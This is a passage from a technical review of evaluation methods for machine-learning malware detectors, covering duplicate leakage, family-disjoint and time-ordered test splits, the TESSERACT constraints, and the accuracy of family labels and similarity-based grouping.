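Liu and colleagues compared a random forest with a graph network, and which one performed better changed once they removed leaked apps. They removed apps only from the test set and left the trained classifiers unchanged. For classifiers that read feature lists, an app counted as leaked only if its features exactly matched those of a training app. For the graph network, which first condenses each app into a list of numbers, they removed apps whose numbers closely resembled those of a training app. Removing apps can change the share of malware in the test set, and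 F1 with it, so they also reported balanced accuracy, which doesn't depend on that share. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the proportion of harmless apps that the classifier correctly passes.

The other comparison they re-examined, by Chen and colleagues, tested a detector that picks the apps it is least certain about each month, has them labelled, and trains on them. The detector still performed best without the leaked apps, but its lead shrank considerably on one of the two datasets. A reader relying on the original results would have chosen the right method but been misled about whether the improvement was worth the trouble.

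Splitting by date removed nearly all near-duplicates from MOTIF, but it left many leaked apps in both of these comparisons. Liu and colleagues attribute the repeats among Android apps to frequent version updates, separate releases for different regions, cloned apps, and online kits that build an app without programming. Developers keep producing such apps, so new ones regularly resemble old ones.

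### Why did one study find almost no effect?

Zhao and colleagues reached the more reassuring conclusion that duplicates make little difference to accuracy. They used features from the Drebin detector to train a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible margin. For each dataset, they built one collection without duplicates and another of the same size drawn at random from the original data. They added equal numbers of harmless apps and ran ten-fold cross-validation. The collections with duplicates usually scored higher, but never by more than 1.32 points. For duplicates in compiled code in the Drebin malware dataset, F1 was 96.8 percent with the duplicates and 95.7 percent without them.

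Three aspects of the study's design could have made the effect look smaller than it was. The most important is that the researchers removed duplicates by comparing code, but the classifier received feature vectors, which can be identical even when the code differs. Some leakage therefore remained even in the collections free of duplicate code. In Drebin, 26.7 percent of the malware samples in that collection still had duplicated feature vectors, compared with 56.7 percent in the other collection. In RmvDroid the figures were 15.7 and 17.6 percent, so the two collections hardly differed in how many samples had duplicated feature vectors.

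On Drebin, 30 points more duplication raised F1 by about 1.1 points. If the effect is linear, removing the remaining 27 points of duplication would lower F1 by about one more point. By this rough estimate, near-duplicates would inflate F1 by a total of around 2 points, which is small.

The second feature is that the deduplicated collection contained more distinct programs, because the two collections were the same size. Larson and Leach found that accuracy on malware images depends on the number of distinct programs in training. The extra variety may therefore have raised the deduplicated collection's score and hidden some of the inflation in the other's.

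Zhao and colleagues also tested models on a fixed set of apps that contained no duplicates of one another. The support vector machine's accuracy differed by at most 0.2 points between training sets with and without duplicates, while decision trees were up to 2.5 points more accurate when trained without them. But the researchers acknowledge that the training sets with duplicates could have included copies of some test apps, so leakage may have partly offset the benefit of more varied training data. The test is better evidence of whether duplicates make training data worse than of how far they inflate a score.

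None of this fully explains such small differences, and Zhao and colleagues say they do not know the reason. Larson and Leach point to the form of the input, since they also found no drop with feature vectors and a large one with images. But Canto and colleagues and Liu and colleagues measured large drops with feature lists, so the level of detail in the input probably matters more than whether it is an image.

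Two studies using Drebin malware allow a fairly close comparison. Canto and colleagues used Drebin-215, which has 5,555 malicious apps, almost exactly as many as the original Drebin collection used by Zhao and colleagues, so the malware is presumably the same. Canto and colleagues described each app by 215 features, while Zhao and colleagues drew on more than 40,000. The support vector machine's recall fell by 3.3 points with 215 features when the test included only unique apps, and by 0.9 points with the larger feature set when the researchers removed duplicate code. The studies used different harmless apps and different tests, so the number of features may not explain the whole difference.

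A short list of features could increase the inflation in two ways. It makes more programs look identical, which raises λ, and it gives the classifier less information about programs with no duplicate, which lowers a_C and widens the gap. But a short list doesn't always produce much inflation. AndroCrawl, another dataset in the Brazilian study, has only 141 features per app and identical counterparts for 46 percent of its apps, yet its scores changed by less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

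Duplicates had a larger effect when Zhao and colleagues used algorithms to sort malware into families without labels. On AMD, a score for how well the clusters matched the known families was 93 percent without duplicate call sequences and 73 percent with them. On Drebin, duplicates tended to improve the match.

### What remains after deduplication

In *The Illusion of Success*, Tegegn and Rubin (2026) retested six Android detectors on more than 115,000 deduplicated apps from 2011 to 2023, always training on older apps than they tested on. F1 ranged from 65.1 to 93.5 percent depending on the period, while papers typically report about 95 percent. The results don't show how much of this shortfall comes from duplicates, because the study also controlled for unreliable labels and for differences between the sources of malicious and harmless apps. Even after near-duplicates are removed, the remaining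 samples can still be related.

They added a deliberately naive classifier that looked only at each app's package name, which Android uses to identify the app. It did about as well as the six detectors and sometimes better. Package names may work because malware writers reuse them across variants. Drebin contains four malicious apps that have "evilsunflower" in their package names but different sequences of operations. Removing apps with duplicate sequences would leave all four in the dataset, and a random split could then put some in the training set and the rest in the test set. Keeping such related apps together requires splitting by family.

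## What happens when whole families, actors or later periods are held out?

Researchers can hold a family, an actor or a later period out of training, and the choice determines what the test score estimates.

| Held out of training | What the test score estimates |
|---|---|
| Whole families | Performance on families that the classifier has never encountered |
| Some of an actor's families | Recognition of a known actor's new tools |
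| Everything from an actor | Performance on malware from an unfamiliar actor |
| Everything after a certain date | Performance on the next period's mixture of old and new families |

For recall, a simple formula connects the family split with the date split. Let ν be the share of next month's malware that belongs to new families, r_K the recall on new variants of known families, and r_N the recall on new families. Then

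recall next month = (1 − ν)·r_K + ν·r_N

A family-disjoint test, in which no family appears in both the training and test sets, estimates r_N. A time-ordered test estimates the weighted average, which can be high even if r_N is low. A random split gives a result close to r_K, probably a little higher, because it also lets the classifier train on variants released after the test samples. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a methods review, therefore treats choosing between a random and a time-ordered split as choosing between two questions, only one of which matters for deployment.

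### Recall from one family to another

Training a classifier on some malware families helps it detect others much better, while training on other families doesn't help at all. In *Small Effect Sizes in Malware Detection?*, Patel, Lu and colleagues (2023) measured this for 184 common families of Windows malware. For each family, they trained a separate copy of MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, on 8,000 of the family's samples and 8,000 harmless files. They then measured that copy's recall on every family. The results form a 184 × 184 table M, in which M[t, v] is the recall on family v after training on family t alone.

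Some rows of the table are low almost throughout because those families have little in common with the rest. Some columns are also low because those families are hard to detect whichever family the classifier trained on. Patel and colleagues built a second table with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, using a standard list of features computed from each file. The pattern was nearly identical, which suggests that the difficulty comes mostly from the families themselves.

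They then used the MalConv table to build family-disjoint splits of a chosen difficulty. For each split they set a target recall τ and a tolerance ε of 0.05, and searched as follows:

1. List every pair of families (t, v) for which M[t, v] is within ε of τ.
2. Draw a pair at random, and propose t for training and v for testing.
3. Accept the pair only if t is also within ε of τ against every test family chosen so far, and v against every training family.
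4. Stop at ten training and ten test families. If the search stalls, increase ε by 0.05 and continue.

The target was 0.9 for Easy splits, 0.5 for Medium and 0.25 for Hard. Patel and colleagues made ten splits at each level and tested four classifiers on them. MalConvGCT is an extended version of MalConv, and the byte n-gram model checks for particular six-byte sequences.

| Test | XGBoost | Byte n-grams | MalConvGCT | MalConv |
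|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal test | 99.64% | 94.87% | 93.29% | 91.14% |
| Easy splits | 99.08% | 79.48% | 83.43% | 85.88% |
| Medium splits | 90.80% | 66.06% | 61.51% | 63.81% |
| Hard splits | 72.80% | 58.52% | 33.49% | 44.73% |

Patel and colleagues call these figures accuracy, but the low ones are more likely to be recall. Half of the 40,000 test files come from the ten test families, so a classifier that never flagged anything would be 50 percent accurate.

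The Easy splits, like the Hard ones, test only on families absent from training. XGBoost lost only 0.6 points between the normal test and the Easy splits, then another 26 between Easy and Hard, so most of its drop comes from the choice of difficult families and very little from holding out families in itself. The other three classifiers also lost more between Easy and Hard than between the normal test and Easy, but holding out families lowered their scores more than it lowered XGBoost's. The byte n-gram model, the closest of the four to matching fixed patterns, lost 15 points on the Easy splits.

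These figures don't show how much performance typically drops when families are held out, because the search chose the Easy families for how well they predict one another. Results for randomly chosen families would probably fall between Easy and Hard. Patel and colleagues came closest to measuring this when they trained MalConv on the families that gave the best average recall on other families. With 5 to 35 such families in training, average recall across all 184 families fluctuated between 71 and 81 percent, and recall on individual families varied greatly. When they trained on the ten families that gave the worst average recall on others, MalConv caught nearly every sample from those ten and almost none from the rest.

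Training on ten families is also far harsher than anything an antivirus company would do. The splits are meant to make differences between methods large enough to measure on a dataset a university can afford. When every method scores above 90 percent, a real improvement can be hard to distinguish from noise. But the splits do not settle which method is better. Byte n-grams beat both neural networks in the normal test, lost to both on the Easy splits, and beat both again on Medium and Hard. The families were also selected using MalConv's own table, so the splits may suit or penalise MalConv and its relative more than the other two methods.

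### 1,500 unseen families

A detector in real use has many more families to learn from. For *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification*, Dambra, Han and colleagues (2023) collected 670 families with 100 samples each, along with 16,611 harmless programs. They trained random forests on static features (taken from the file itself), on dynamic features (recorded while the program ran for a few minutes in a sandbox, an isolated test machine), and on both together. They tested the classifiers first by ordinary cross-validation, then on 18,000 samples from 1,500 other families and on 16,500 samples that antivirus products had flagged without giving a usable family name.

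| Features | Recall, known families | Recall, unseen families | Recall, unnamed malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 95.7% | 81.5% | 94.3% |
| Dynamic | 89.2% | 89.8% | 80.5% |
| Both | 93.4% | 90.8% | 98.5% |

The static classifier lost 14 points on unseen families, while the dynamic one lost none. Dambra and colleagues explain that static features work much like signatures, picking out byte sequences peculiar to known malware. A new family may have new code but still do familiar things, such as changing the same system settings. This explanation fits the unseen families but not the unnamed malware, where the dynamic classifier did much worse than the static one. Some of the unnamed files may be variants of known families, which would help the static classifier but would not explain why the dynamic one did so badly.

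Dambra and colleagues found that recall on unseen families rose as they added families to the training data, and that dynamic features outperformed static ones only when there were many training families. Training on only ten families, as in Patel and colleagues' splits, would put any method at a disadvantage.

Family sizes also affected recall on unseen families, though this did not show up in cross-validation. Dambra and colleagues built a second training set in which a few families had many samples and most had very few, as in the MOTIF dataset. The static classifier's recall was 96.0 percent in cross-validation, as good as before, but 65.3 percent on unseen families. The researchers attribute the loss to the many families with too few samples to learn from. The second set also had only 4,821 malicious samples for the same 16,611 harmless ones, so the shortage of malware may have contributed.

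A detector can have high average recall and still miss some families entirely. *VOLTRON* (2025) describes an Android detector tested by five-fold cross-validation, with each family kept in a single fold. It caught 95.2 percent of malware from new families, compared with 89.1 percent for MaMaDroid, an established detector that models the order in which an app calls Android's functions. But the *VOLTRON* detector missed every sample from 7 of the 54 test families.

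A few samples of a new family may not be enough to fix this. *Phantomware* (2026) trained MalConv on about 44,500 malware samples, only five of them from a target family, and tested it on that family's ten most recent samples. It repeated this for 57 families. MalConv caught all ten samples for 34 families and missed between one and nine for the other 23. The test imitates the first days of a new campaign, when analysts have found a handful of files. However, it is unclear how much the five samples helped, because there is no matching run that leaves them out.

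### Attribution to a country

Holding out an actor requires knowing who wrote each sample, which is seldom certain. The closest tests come from attribution research, where the classifier has to identify the actor. Most of this work concerns advanced persistent threats (APTs), which are long-running, targeted intrusions and the malware used in them. Many APTs are allegedly the work of states.

Rosenberg, Sicard and David (2017), in *DeepAPT*, trained a neural network to tell Chinese from Russian APT malware. They used 1,600 training files and 500 test files from each country, and no malware family appeared in both sets. They ran each file in a sandbox, treated the resulting report as plain text, and recorded which of 50,000 common words it contained. The network classified 94.6 percent of the test files correctly.

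Rosenberg, Sicard and David conclude that different cyber units in one country work more like each other than like units in the other country. The result shows that one country's families have something in common, but it may not be a way of writing code. Addresses of command servers, the machines from which attackers control their malware, were among the most influential words. Human analysts also rely on shared command servers to attribute malware. If a family in the training set and one in the test set contacted the same server, the network could link them by that address alone. A stricter test would keep families that share servers on the same side of the split, or remove the addresses.

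The labels may also be wrong, because they came from published analyses and states sometimes plant false clues, such as text in a foreign language or data copied from another group's malware. If such a clue misled both the analysts and the network, the test would count the network's mistake as a success. The 94.6 percent therefore measures how often the network agreed with analysts. It is also less precise than 1,000 test files would suggest, because the network's answers for files from the same family tend to be right or wrong together.

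Rosenberg, Sicard and David (2019) raised accuracy to 98.6 percent in a follow-up, *End-to-End Deep Neural Networks and Transfer Learning*, by reusing features from a network they had trained to recognise APT families. A test that reuses features this way is family-disjoint only if the first network never trained on the test families.

Both studies test whether a classifier can recognise new tools from a country in its training data. Neither holds out a country, and a two-way classifier would have to label a third country's malware Chinese or Russian. The studies also do not measure detection, because every file is malicious. A detection test would train a classifier on harmless software and malware from some actors, then measure recall on malware from the remaining actors.

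Few datasets would support a test that holds out whole threat groups. In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) used antivirus labels to tag malicious files with threat groups, but only 16,170 of 1.6 million files, or 1 percent, received a tag. Only six groups had enough training files for a classifier to learn them. Even with more data, the split would depend on how analysts label groups. If they tracked one organisation under two names, its malware could end up in both the training and test sets.

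### The TESSERACT rules for time-ordered tests

Dates are easier to obtain than actors, though they can also be wrong. The best-known rules for time-ordered tests of malware detectors come from TESSERACT, which Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues published in 2019 and Kan and colleagues later extended. There are three constraints:

- **C1:** every training sample must be older than every test sample.
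- **C2:** within each test period, the harmless and malicious samples must come from the same dates.
- **C3:** the share of malware in the test data must match its share in real use.

C1 stops the classifier from training on data from later than the test period. Cross-validation breaks this rule. It also scatters each family across the folds, so the training data almost always includes some variants of every family in the test. Without C2, the malware could be older than the harmless apps, and a classifier could separate them by which version of Android's functions they use. C3 matters because precision and F1 depend on how common malware is. For Android, estimates of the share of malware ranged from 6 to 18.8 percent, and the researchers used 10 percent.

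The 2019 paper that Kan and colleagues extended measured the effect of breaking these rules in a test. It trained and tested two detectors, MaMaDroid and Drebin, on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. Malware made up 10 percent of both the training and test data.

| Test | F1, Drebin | F1, MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation, ignoring dates | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Training on newer apps, testing on older ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
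| Harmless and malicious apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Breaking C3 as well would have hidden nearly all of this loss. With 90 percent malware in both training and test data, Drebin's F1 was 0.98 in cross-validation and 0.94 in the time-ordered test, and MaMaDroid's was 0.97 and 0.96. Scores this high are easy to get when nine files in ten are malicious, since a program that flags everything has a precision of 0.9, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.95.

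A single F1 for two years of test data doesn't show how quickly a detector deteriorates. The TESSERACT researchers therefore divide the test period into N slots, usually months, and calculate the score f(x_k) separately for each. They summarise the resulting curve by its area under time (AUT):

AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(x_k) + f(x_{k+1})] / 2, summed over k = 1 to N − 1

Each term is the average of two neighbouring months' scores, and dividing by N − 1 keeps the result between 0 and 1. If F1 were 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in three successive months, AUT would be (0.8 + 0.6) / 2, or 0.7. A detector with a constant F1 of 0.7 would have the same AUT, so the monthly curve is worth showing too.

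Over 24 months, Drebin had an AUT of 0.58 and MaMaDroid 0.32. A neural network later called DeepDrebin, which used Drebin's features, had 0.64. In the original publications, MaMaDroid had the highest F1 of the three. Drebin and the neural network scored about the same in cross-validation with a realistic share of malware. In the time-ordered test, Drebin was better for the first few months, but the neural network was better over the full two years. Someone who retrains a detector every quarter might therefore prefer Drebin, while someone who can't retrain it might prefer the network.

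### Why do scores fall over time?

A detector can do worse on later malware because new families appear, but also because known families change, Android gains new functions, and app stores attract different kinds of apps. *TIF* (2025), a study of detectors designed to withstand such changes, acknowledges that splitting by date does not separate these causes.

New families cannot fully explain why classifiers do worse on later samples. *AndroTruth* (2025) trained classifiers to name the family of an Android sample, then tested them on later samples from the same families. Performance was substantially worse than in random five-fold cross-validation, though having less data from earlier years may also have played a part. The date split of MOTIF, where accuracy was less than half that of random splits, is another example of a time-ordered test that is difficult without new families, since a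 classifier that names families can only be right about families it has learned.

A date split can still leave plenty of family leakage. If a family is active for three years and the cutoff falls within them, its early variants go into training and its later ones into the test set. This is appropriate for forecasting next month's performance, because attackers will release more variants of known families, but the resulting score doesn't measure recall on new families.

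### Eighteen time-ordered splits

One date split may also be unusually easy or hard, so Tegegn and Rubin tested six Android detectors on 18 splits, each with two years of training data followed by two years of test data. Ten splits used AndroZoo, a public collection of apps, and eight used malware from VirusShare, a public malware repository. The AndroZoo splits took both harmless and malicious apps from the Google Play store, so detectors could not tell them apart by differences between app stores.

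The F1 scores of 65.1 to 93.5 percent on AndroZoo are averages over the six detectors, on test sets that were half malware. The table shows some of the splits, with recall for each test year.

| Training years | Test years | F1 | Recall, first test year | Recall, second test year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–2012 | 2013–2014 | 65.1% | 68.2% | 52.7% |
| 2014–2015 | 2016–2017 | 65.5% | 74.9% | 31.1% |
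| 2016–2017 | 2018–2019 | 88.3% | 87.3% | 80.1% |
| 2018–2019 | 2020–2021 | 79.0% | 78.4% | 63.1% |
| 2019–2020 | 2021–2022 | 93.5% | 94.4% | 86.8% |
| 2020–2021 | 2022–2023 | 91.9% | 85.7% | 87.8% |

Across all ten AndroZoo splits, recall averaged 80.3 percent in the first test year and 67.4 percent in the second. The split with the most training data, 2014–2015, had the lowest recall, so a shortage of samples doesn't explain the poor results. The detectors also tended to fail on the same apps. In that split, 73 percent of the apps misclassified by Drebin or another detector, RevealDroid, were misclassified by both. As with the families in Patel and colleagues' table, the difficulty seems to depend more on the malware than on the method.

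Most of the errors were missed malware. On average, the detectors correctly labeled 91.1 percent of harmless apps but only 73.9 percent of malicious ones. Tegegn and Rubin infer that classifiers tend to label an app harmless when it doesn't resemble anything in their training data. MalConv behaved the same way after training on the ten least informative families. When Tegegn and Rubin reduced malware to 10 percent of the test apps, recall stayed the same but precision fell, and F1 dropped by an average of 19.7 percent.

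The VirusShare splits gave higher scores because their malicious and harmless apps came from different sources. VirusShare supplied only malware, so the harmless apps had to come from AndroZoo. The malicious apps averaged 7.3 megabytes and the harmless ones 17.5. Ranking apps by size alone gave an average precision of 72.3 percent, compared with 51.6 percent on AndroZoo, where guessing would give about 50. File size is a source shortcut, a feature that predicts the label only because it indicates which dataset a sample came from. Recall on the VirusShare splits fell by just 2.2 points from the first test year to the second. The difference between the two sources persisted from year to year, which probably hid some of the deterioration seen on the AndroZoo splits.

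Tegegn and Rubin's deliberately naive classifier did well on both collections. It reads the names of an app's code packages and included libraries, and uses the 1,000 most informative ones. Its F1 was on average only about 5 percent below that of Drebin, the best of the six detectors, and it beat all six on the AndroZoo split that starts in 2018. The names need not reflect what the code does, and an attacker can change them very easily. They may work because variants of a family reuse them, but separate families may also use the same libraries or app-building kits. Repeating the test with whole families held out would help distinguish these explanations, since the names would help detect new families only if those families shared libraries or kits with the ones used in training.

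Each of the six detectors came first on some measure in at least one split. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) calls this dependence on the chosen dates "temporal luck" and proposes reporting the mean and standard deviation of AUT over several splits. On one dataset, Drebin had a mean AUT of 0.72 with a standard deviation of 0.06, slightly ahead of DeepDrebin, a neural network, which had a mean of 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.10. DeepDrebin had been ahead on the single split used in the 2019 TESSERACT paper.

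Researchers can also combine a date split with other kinds of grouping. *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026) describes a test that keeps one file from each set with identical executable code, then divides the malware by date. Malware seen up to October 2019 is used for training, malware from the next two months for tuning, and malware from January to September 2020 for testing. The harmless files are grouped by software component, so that versions of one program never appear on both sides. Most family-disjoint tests don't group harmless files this way. A classifier trained on version 5 of a harmless program is less likely to flag version 6, so the measured false positive rate will be lower than it would be on unfamiliar software. Malware families can still cross the date boundary in this design, so it estimates performance on a mixture of old and new families.

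### Are family-disjoint tests too pessimistic?

Most of the malware that antivirus products encounter comes from families that analysts already know. A test containing only new families may therefore make a detector look much worse than it would be for users. EMBER2024 supports this objection. Joyce and colleagues trained a detector on files from 52 weeks and tested it on files from the next 12 weeks. Twelve large families accounted for 34 percent of all the malware. Only 2,709 of the 303,000 malicious test files (0.9 percent) came from the 75 new families with at least ten files.

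That percentage is a minimum because it omits new families with fewer than ten files, and because about 16 percent of the malware in the dataset has no family label. It also applies to a detector at most 12 weeks out of date. The share of new families presumably grows as a detector ages, which may be one reason recall fell further in Tegegn and Rubin's second test year. Still, a family-disjoint score would be a poor substitute for a time-ordered test when forecasting a detector's performance over the next few months.

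However, such a forecast gives almost no information about how well a detector handles new families. If the EMBER2024 detector had missed every one of those 2,709 files, its overall recall would have fallen by less than one percentage point. Dambra and colleagues' static classifier shows the same effect. Its recall was 95.7 percent on known families and 81.5 percent on unseen ones. By the formula at the start of this section, its overall recall would be 95.6 percent if 1 percent of malware came from new families, 92.9 percent if 20 percent did, and 88.6 percent if 50 percent did.

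Counting files also understates the importance of new families. An attacker who repacks a program for every victim produces thousands of files, while a new family used against a few hospitals may produce ten. As Liu and colleagues argued, a trained classifier is also least needed for known families. According to the 2019 TESSERACT paper, a classifier trained on one variant of a family should be expected to find the others, so finding them in tests on past malware is weak evidence of quality.

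How much harder new families are to detect depends on the detector, and the measure used can exaggerate the difference. Joyce and colleagues report the area under the precision-recall curve, which was 0.997 on the full test set and 0.899 when the only malware was the 2,709 files from new families. But malware made up half of the first test set and under 1 percent of the second. On the full test set, the detector caught 94.5 percent of malware at a false positive rate of 1 percent, which gives a precision of 99 percent. With the same recall and false positive rate, precision on the second set would be only 46 percent. The drop in area therefore doesn't show whether recall fell, or by how much.

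A fairer comparison is with the dataset's 6,315 "challenge" files, malware that no antivirus product on the scanning service VirusTotal detected at first. Joyce and colleagues tested these against the same harmless files. There were more than twice as many challenge files as files from new families, which should have raised the area, but it was only 0.572. This detector was much worse at catching malware that antivirus products had initially missed than malware from new families.

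## How are samples grouped, and what if the groups are wrong?

Holding out families requires knowing which samples belong to which family. Researchers rarely have the source code, so they infer which files are related from antivirus labels, published analyses, or similarities between the files. All of these methods produce errors that can divide one family into several groups, which may then fall on opposite sides of the split, or put unrelated families into one group.

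Two measures describe these mistakes. Grouping precision is the share of samples that belong to the most common family in their group, so it falls when a method puts different families in the same group. Grouping recall is the share of samples that are in their family's largest group, so it falls when a method splits a family across groups. These measures are different from a detector's precision and recall.

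### Family names from antivirus products

VirusTotal scans each file with dozens of antivirus products, and each product that flags the file returns its own label. AVClass, a free tool, condenses these labels into one family name. Sebastián, Rivera and colleagues (2016), in *AVCLASS*, illustrate it with a file that has labels from ten products. Four labels contain the name Solimba, two Firseria and two Outbrowse, and the other two contain no family name. AVClass processes them as follows:

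1. **Remove duplicates.** Some products copy others' labels. One of the four Solimba labels is a copy, which leaves three.
2. **Normalise.** AVClass cuts off suffixes, splits each label into words, converts them to lower case and drops very short ones. "W32/Solimba.B!Eldorado" becomes "solimba" and "eldorado".
3. **Drop generic words.** These include "trojan", "adware" and "eldorado". A word counts as generic if it occurs in the labels of more than eight known families.
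4. **Replace aliases.** Solimba is another name for Firseria, so its three votes go to Firseria.
5. **Vote.** AVClass ignores names that only one product uses and picks the most common of the rest. Firseria wins by five votes to two.

Without the alias, the file would have been labeled Solimba, with three votes. Another file from the same family might have been labeled Firseria, and a split by family name could then have separated the two files.

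AVClass treats one name as an alias of another if more than 94 percent of the files that carry the first name also carry the second. The rule doesn't check the reverse, so a rare name that usually appears beside a common one can be mistaken for its alias. Joyce, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *ClarAVy*, ran this alias search on about 40 million scan reports. At least 46 percent of the 4,117 new pairs it returned included a fragment that was not a family name. Their tool, ClarAVy, requires the overlap to hold in both directions unless the two names are spelled alike.

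Missed aliases can be just as damaging. On Malicia, a dataset of 9,908 Windows samples, AVClass had a grouping F1 of only 62 percent. Sebastián and colleagues attribute this largely to AVClass not detecting that "smartfortress" is an alias for Winwebsec, the family that makes up 59 percent of the dataset. Adding the alias by hand raised F1 by 18 points.

### Wrong names and wrong groups

Detailed threat reports are a better source of names, but a much slower one. For *MOTIF*, Joyce, Amlani and colleagues (2021) reviewed thousands of reports and found 644 that analysed the malware closely enough and gave file hashes. They treated a new name as an alias if the malware had only been rebranded, but as a new family if it had also gained significant new functions. Some MOTIF families are therefore variants of each other, and a split by MOTIF's labels can put one variant in the training set and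 another in the test set.

Measured against these labels, AVClass groups samples better than it names them. It gave the correct name to 46.8 percent of the MOTIF samples, but its grouping precision was 76 percent and its grouping recall 67 percent. A split needs only the groups, so it is still correct if a tool gives every member of a family the same wrong name, as long as no other family shares that name.

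ClarAVy named 64 percent of the MOTIF samples correctly, compared with 54 percent for AVClass at its best. Better voting can't fix every error, because for 19 percent of the samples no antivirus product gave the right name. Some of ClarAVy's errors may even help when splitting a dataset. In another dataset, MalPedia, it wrongly labelled 168 files as Zeus, but 133 of them came from families built on Zeus's source code, such as Citadel and Gameover Zeus. Anyone who defines a family by its code base would want these files on the same side of the split as Zeus.

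Inconsistent labelling errors are worse. *AndroTruth*, whose labels come from expert reports, contains 1,173 samples of the banking trojan Godfather. ClarAVy labelled 145 of them as Cerberus, the older family from which Godfather descends. Splitting by ClarAVy's labels could put those 145 samples in the training set and other Godfather samples in the test set.

Agreement between tools also doesn't guarantee a correct label. AVClass and ClarAVy agreed on a wrong name for 25 percent of the *AndroTruth* samples that both could name. Both tools read the same antivirus labels, so they repeat the same mistakes.

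### Linking similar files

Researchers can also group files by comparing their contents instead of their family names. A fuzzy hash such as ssdeep gives similar files similar hashes, and two of these hashes can be compared to get a similarity score from 0 to 100. A structural hash is computed from selected parts of a program, such as the list of outside functions it uses, and two of these hashes either match or don't.

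With a fuzzy hash, the researcher scores pairs of files for similarity and links those that reach a threshold. The researcher then merges the links into connected groups, so that any two files joined by a chain of links end up together. This is necessary because if X resembles Y and Y resembles Z, putting X and Z on opposite sides of the split would separate Y from one of them. Larson and Leach grouped near-duplicate images this way.

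An invented example with five samples shows the weakness of merging. A1, A2 and A3 belong to one family and B1 and B2 to another, but A3 and B1 look alike because their authors used the same installer.

| Pair | Similarity | Same family? |
|---|---|---|
| A1 and A2 | 90 | yes |
| B1 and B2 | 85 | yes |
| A3 and B1 | 74 | no |
| A2 and A3 | 71 | yes |
| All other pairs | below 60 | |

The groups depend on the threshold:

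| Threshold | Groups | Grouping precision | Grouping recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | A1, A2, A3, B1, B2 | 60% | 100% |
| 73 | A1, A2 / A3, B1, B2 | 80% | 80% |
| 80 | A1, A2 / A3 / B1, B2 | 100% | 80% |

At a threshold of 70, one false link merges the two families, although A1 and B2 have little in common. A threshold of 80 misses the link between A2 and A3, so A3 can end up in the test set while its relatives are in training. A threshold of 73 produces both errors. No threshold groups both families correctly, because the false link is stronger than one of the true ones. If the researcher recognised the installer and ignored the link it creates, a threshold of 70 would work.

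### How often do similar files belong to different families?

Both grouping errors occur with real malware. Packing disguises related samples, and *On Malware Diversity and Similarity* (Vitale, 2025) explains that shared packers and compilers also make unrelated families look alike.

*Family Ties* (Vitale, van Liebergen and colleagues, 2025) measured how often grouping samples by similarity goes wrong. The researchers combined Malicia, MOTIF and the balanced collection from Dambra and colleagues into a set of 79,993 Windows samples with 1,177 family names. They grouped the samples 11 times, using a different static feature each time. For ssdeep, they linked files that scored at least 70 and merged linked files into groups. For TLSH, another fuzzy hash, they used a clustering method designed for it. The other nine features had to match exactly. The fourth column below is calculated from their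 counts.

| Feature | What it compares | Groups of two or more | Share of these with several families | Grouping precision | Grouping recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authentihash | program without signature or appended data | 500 | 1% | 99.7% | 2.6% |
| Certificate thumbprint | signing certificate | 858 | 14% | 99.4% | 4.0% |
| Certificate subject | name of the certificate's holder | 693 | 20% | 99.1% | 5.0% |
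| ssdeep | whole file, approximately | 6,501 | 7% | 96.7% | 17.2% |
| PEhash | selected header fields | 6,025 | 7% | 96.3% | 23.0% |
| TLSH | whole file, approximately | 6,613 | 8% | 95.9% | 17.4% |
| vhash | structure, by VirusTotal's secret method | 7,889 | 15% | 93.9% | 18.3% |
| Icon hash | exact icon | 3,057 | 24% | 88.8% | 18.6% |
| RichPE | traces of the compiler tools | 3,677 | 18% | 88.7% | 21.1% |
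| Imphash | imported functions | 5,638 | 14% | 87.3% | 32.1% |
| Icon dhash | appearance of the icon | 2,692 | 33% | 85.6% | 20.3% |

The precision figures are inflated because most features leave many samples in groups of one, which cannot mix families. Grouping by certificate subject leaves 72,003 samples in such groups. Excluding groups of one lowers precision from 99.1 to 91.1 percent for the certificate subject and from 85.6 to 70.8 percent for the icon dhash.

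The most common identifiable cause of mixed groups was the tools malware authors use to build their files. Packers could explain 20 percent of the mixed groups, self-extracting archives 6 percent, and installers and script converters 4 percent each. One ssdeep group contained 173 samples from 19 families, all made from AutoIt scripts. The largest, with 310 samples from five families, came from the Inno Setup installer. Imphash can group samples from different families because packers hide a program's real list of imported functions behind a very short one, and different packers can produce the same short list. Generic icons joined as many as 100 families in one group. These explanations rest on correlation, and 63 percent of the mixed groups had no identified explanation.

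In some of the mixed groups, the grouping was correct and the family labels were wrong. Authentihash produced only seven mixed groups, and the files in each had the same code and data, so they must have belonged to one family. Vitale and colleagues therefore recommend Authentihash for finding label errors.

They consider precision more important than recall, because an analyst who labels one file in a group may want to apply the label to the rest. For splitting a dataset, low recall is the greater problem. Even the best feature, imphash, left two thirds of the samples outside their family's largest group. Grouping by any one of these features would scatter most families over many groups, so a split based on those groups would leave a lot of family leakage.

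Grouping the same samples by AVClass names gave 91 percent precision and 87 percent recall. This comparison favours AVClass, because it also supplied the reference labels for the 67,000 samples from Dambra and colleagues. Family names are still probably a better basis for a split, with similarity links added to catch missed aliases and unnamed relatives.

Vitale and colleagues put each of the 35,766 samples built with shared tools in its own group, which raised imphash's precision to 97.6 percent. But a random split could then separate any of those samples from its relatives. For a split, it would be better to ignore only the similarity links between these samples and keep the links from their family names.

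### Assigning groups to folds

A simple way to build folds for grouped cross-validation is to take the groups from largest to smallest and add each one to the fold with the fewest samples so far. A stratified version is also designed to give every fold a similar ratio of malicious to harmless files.

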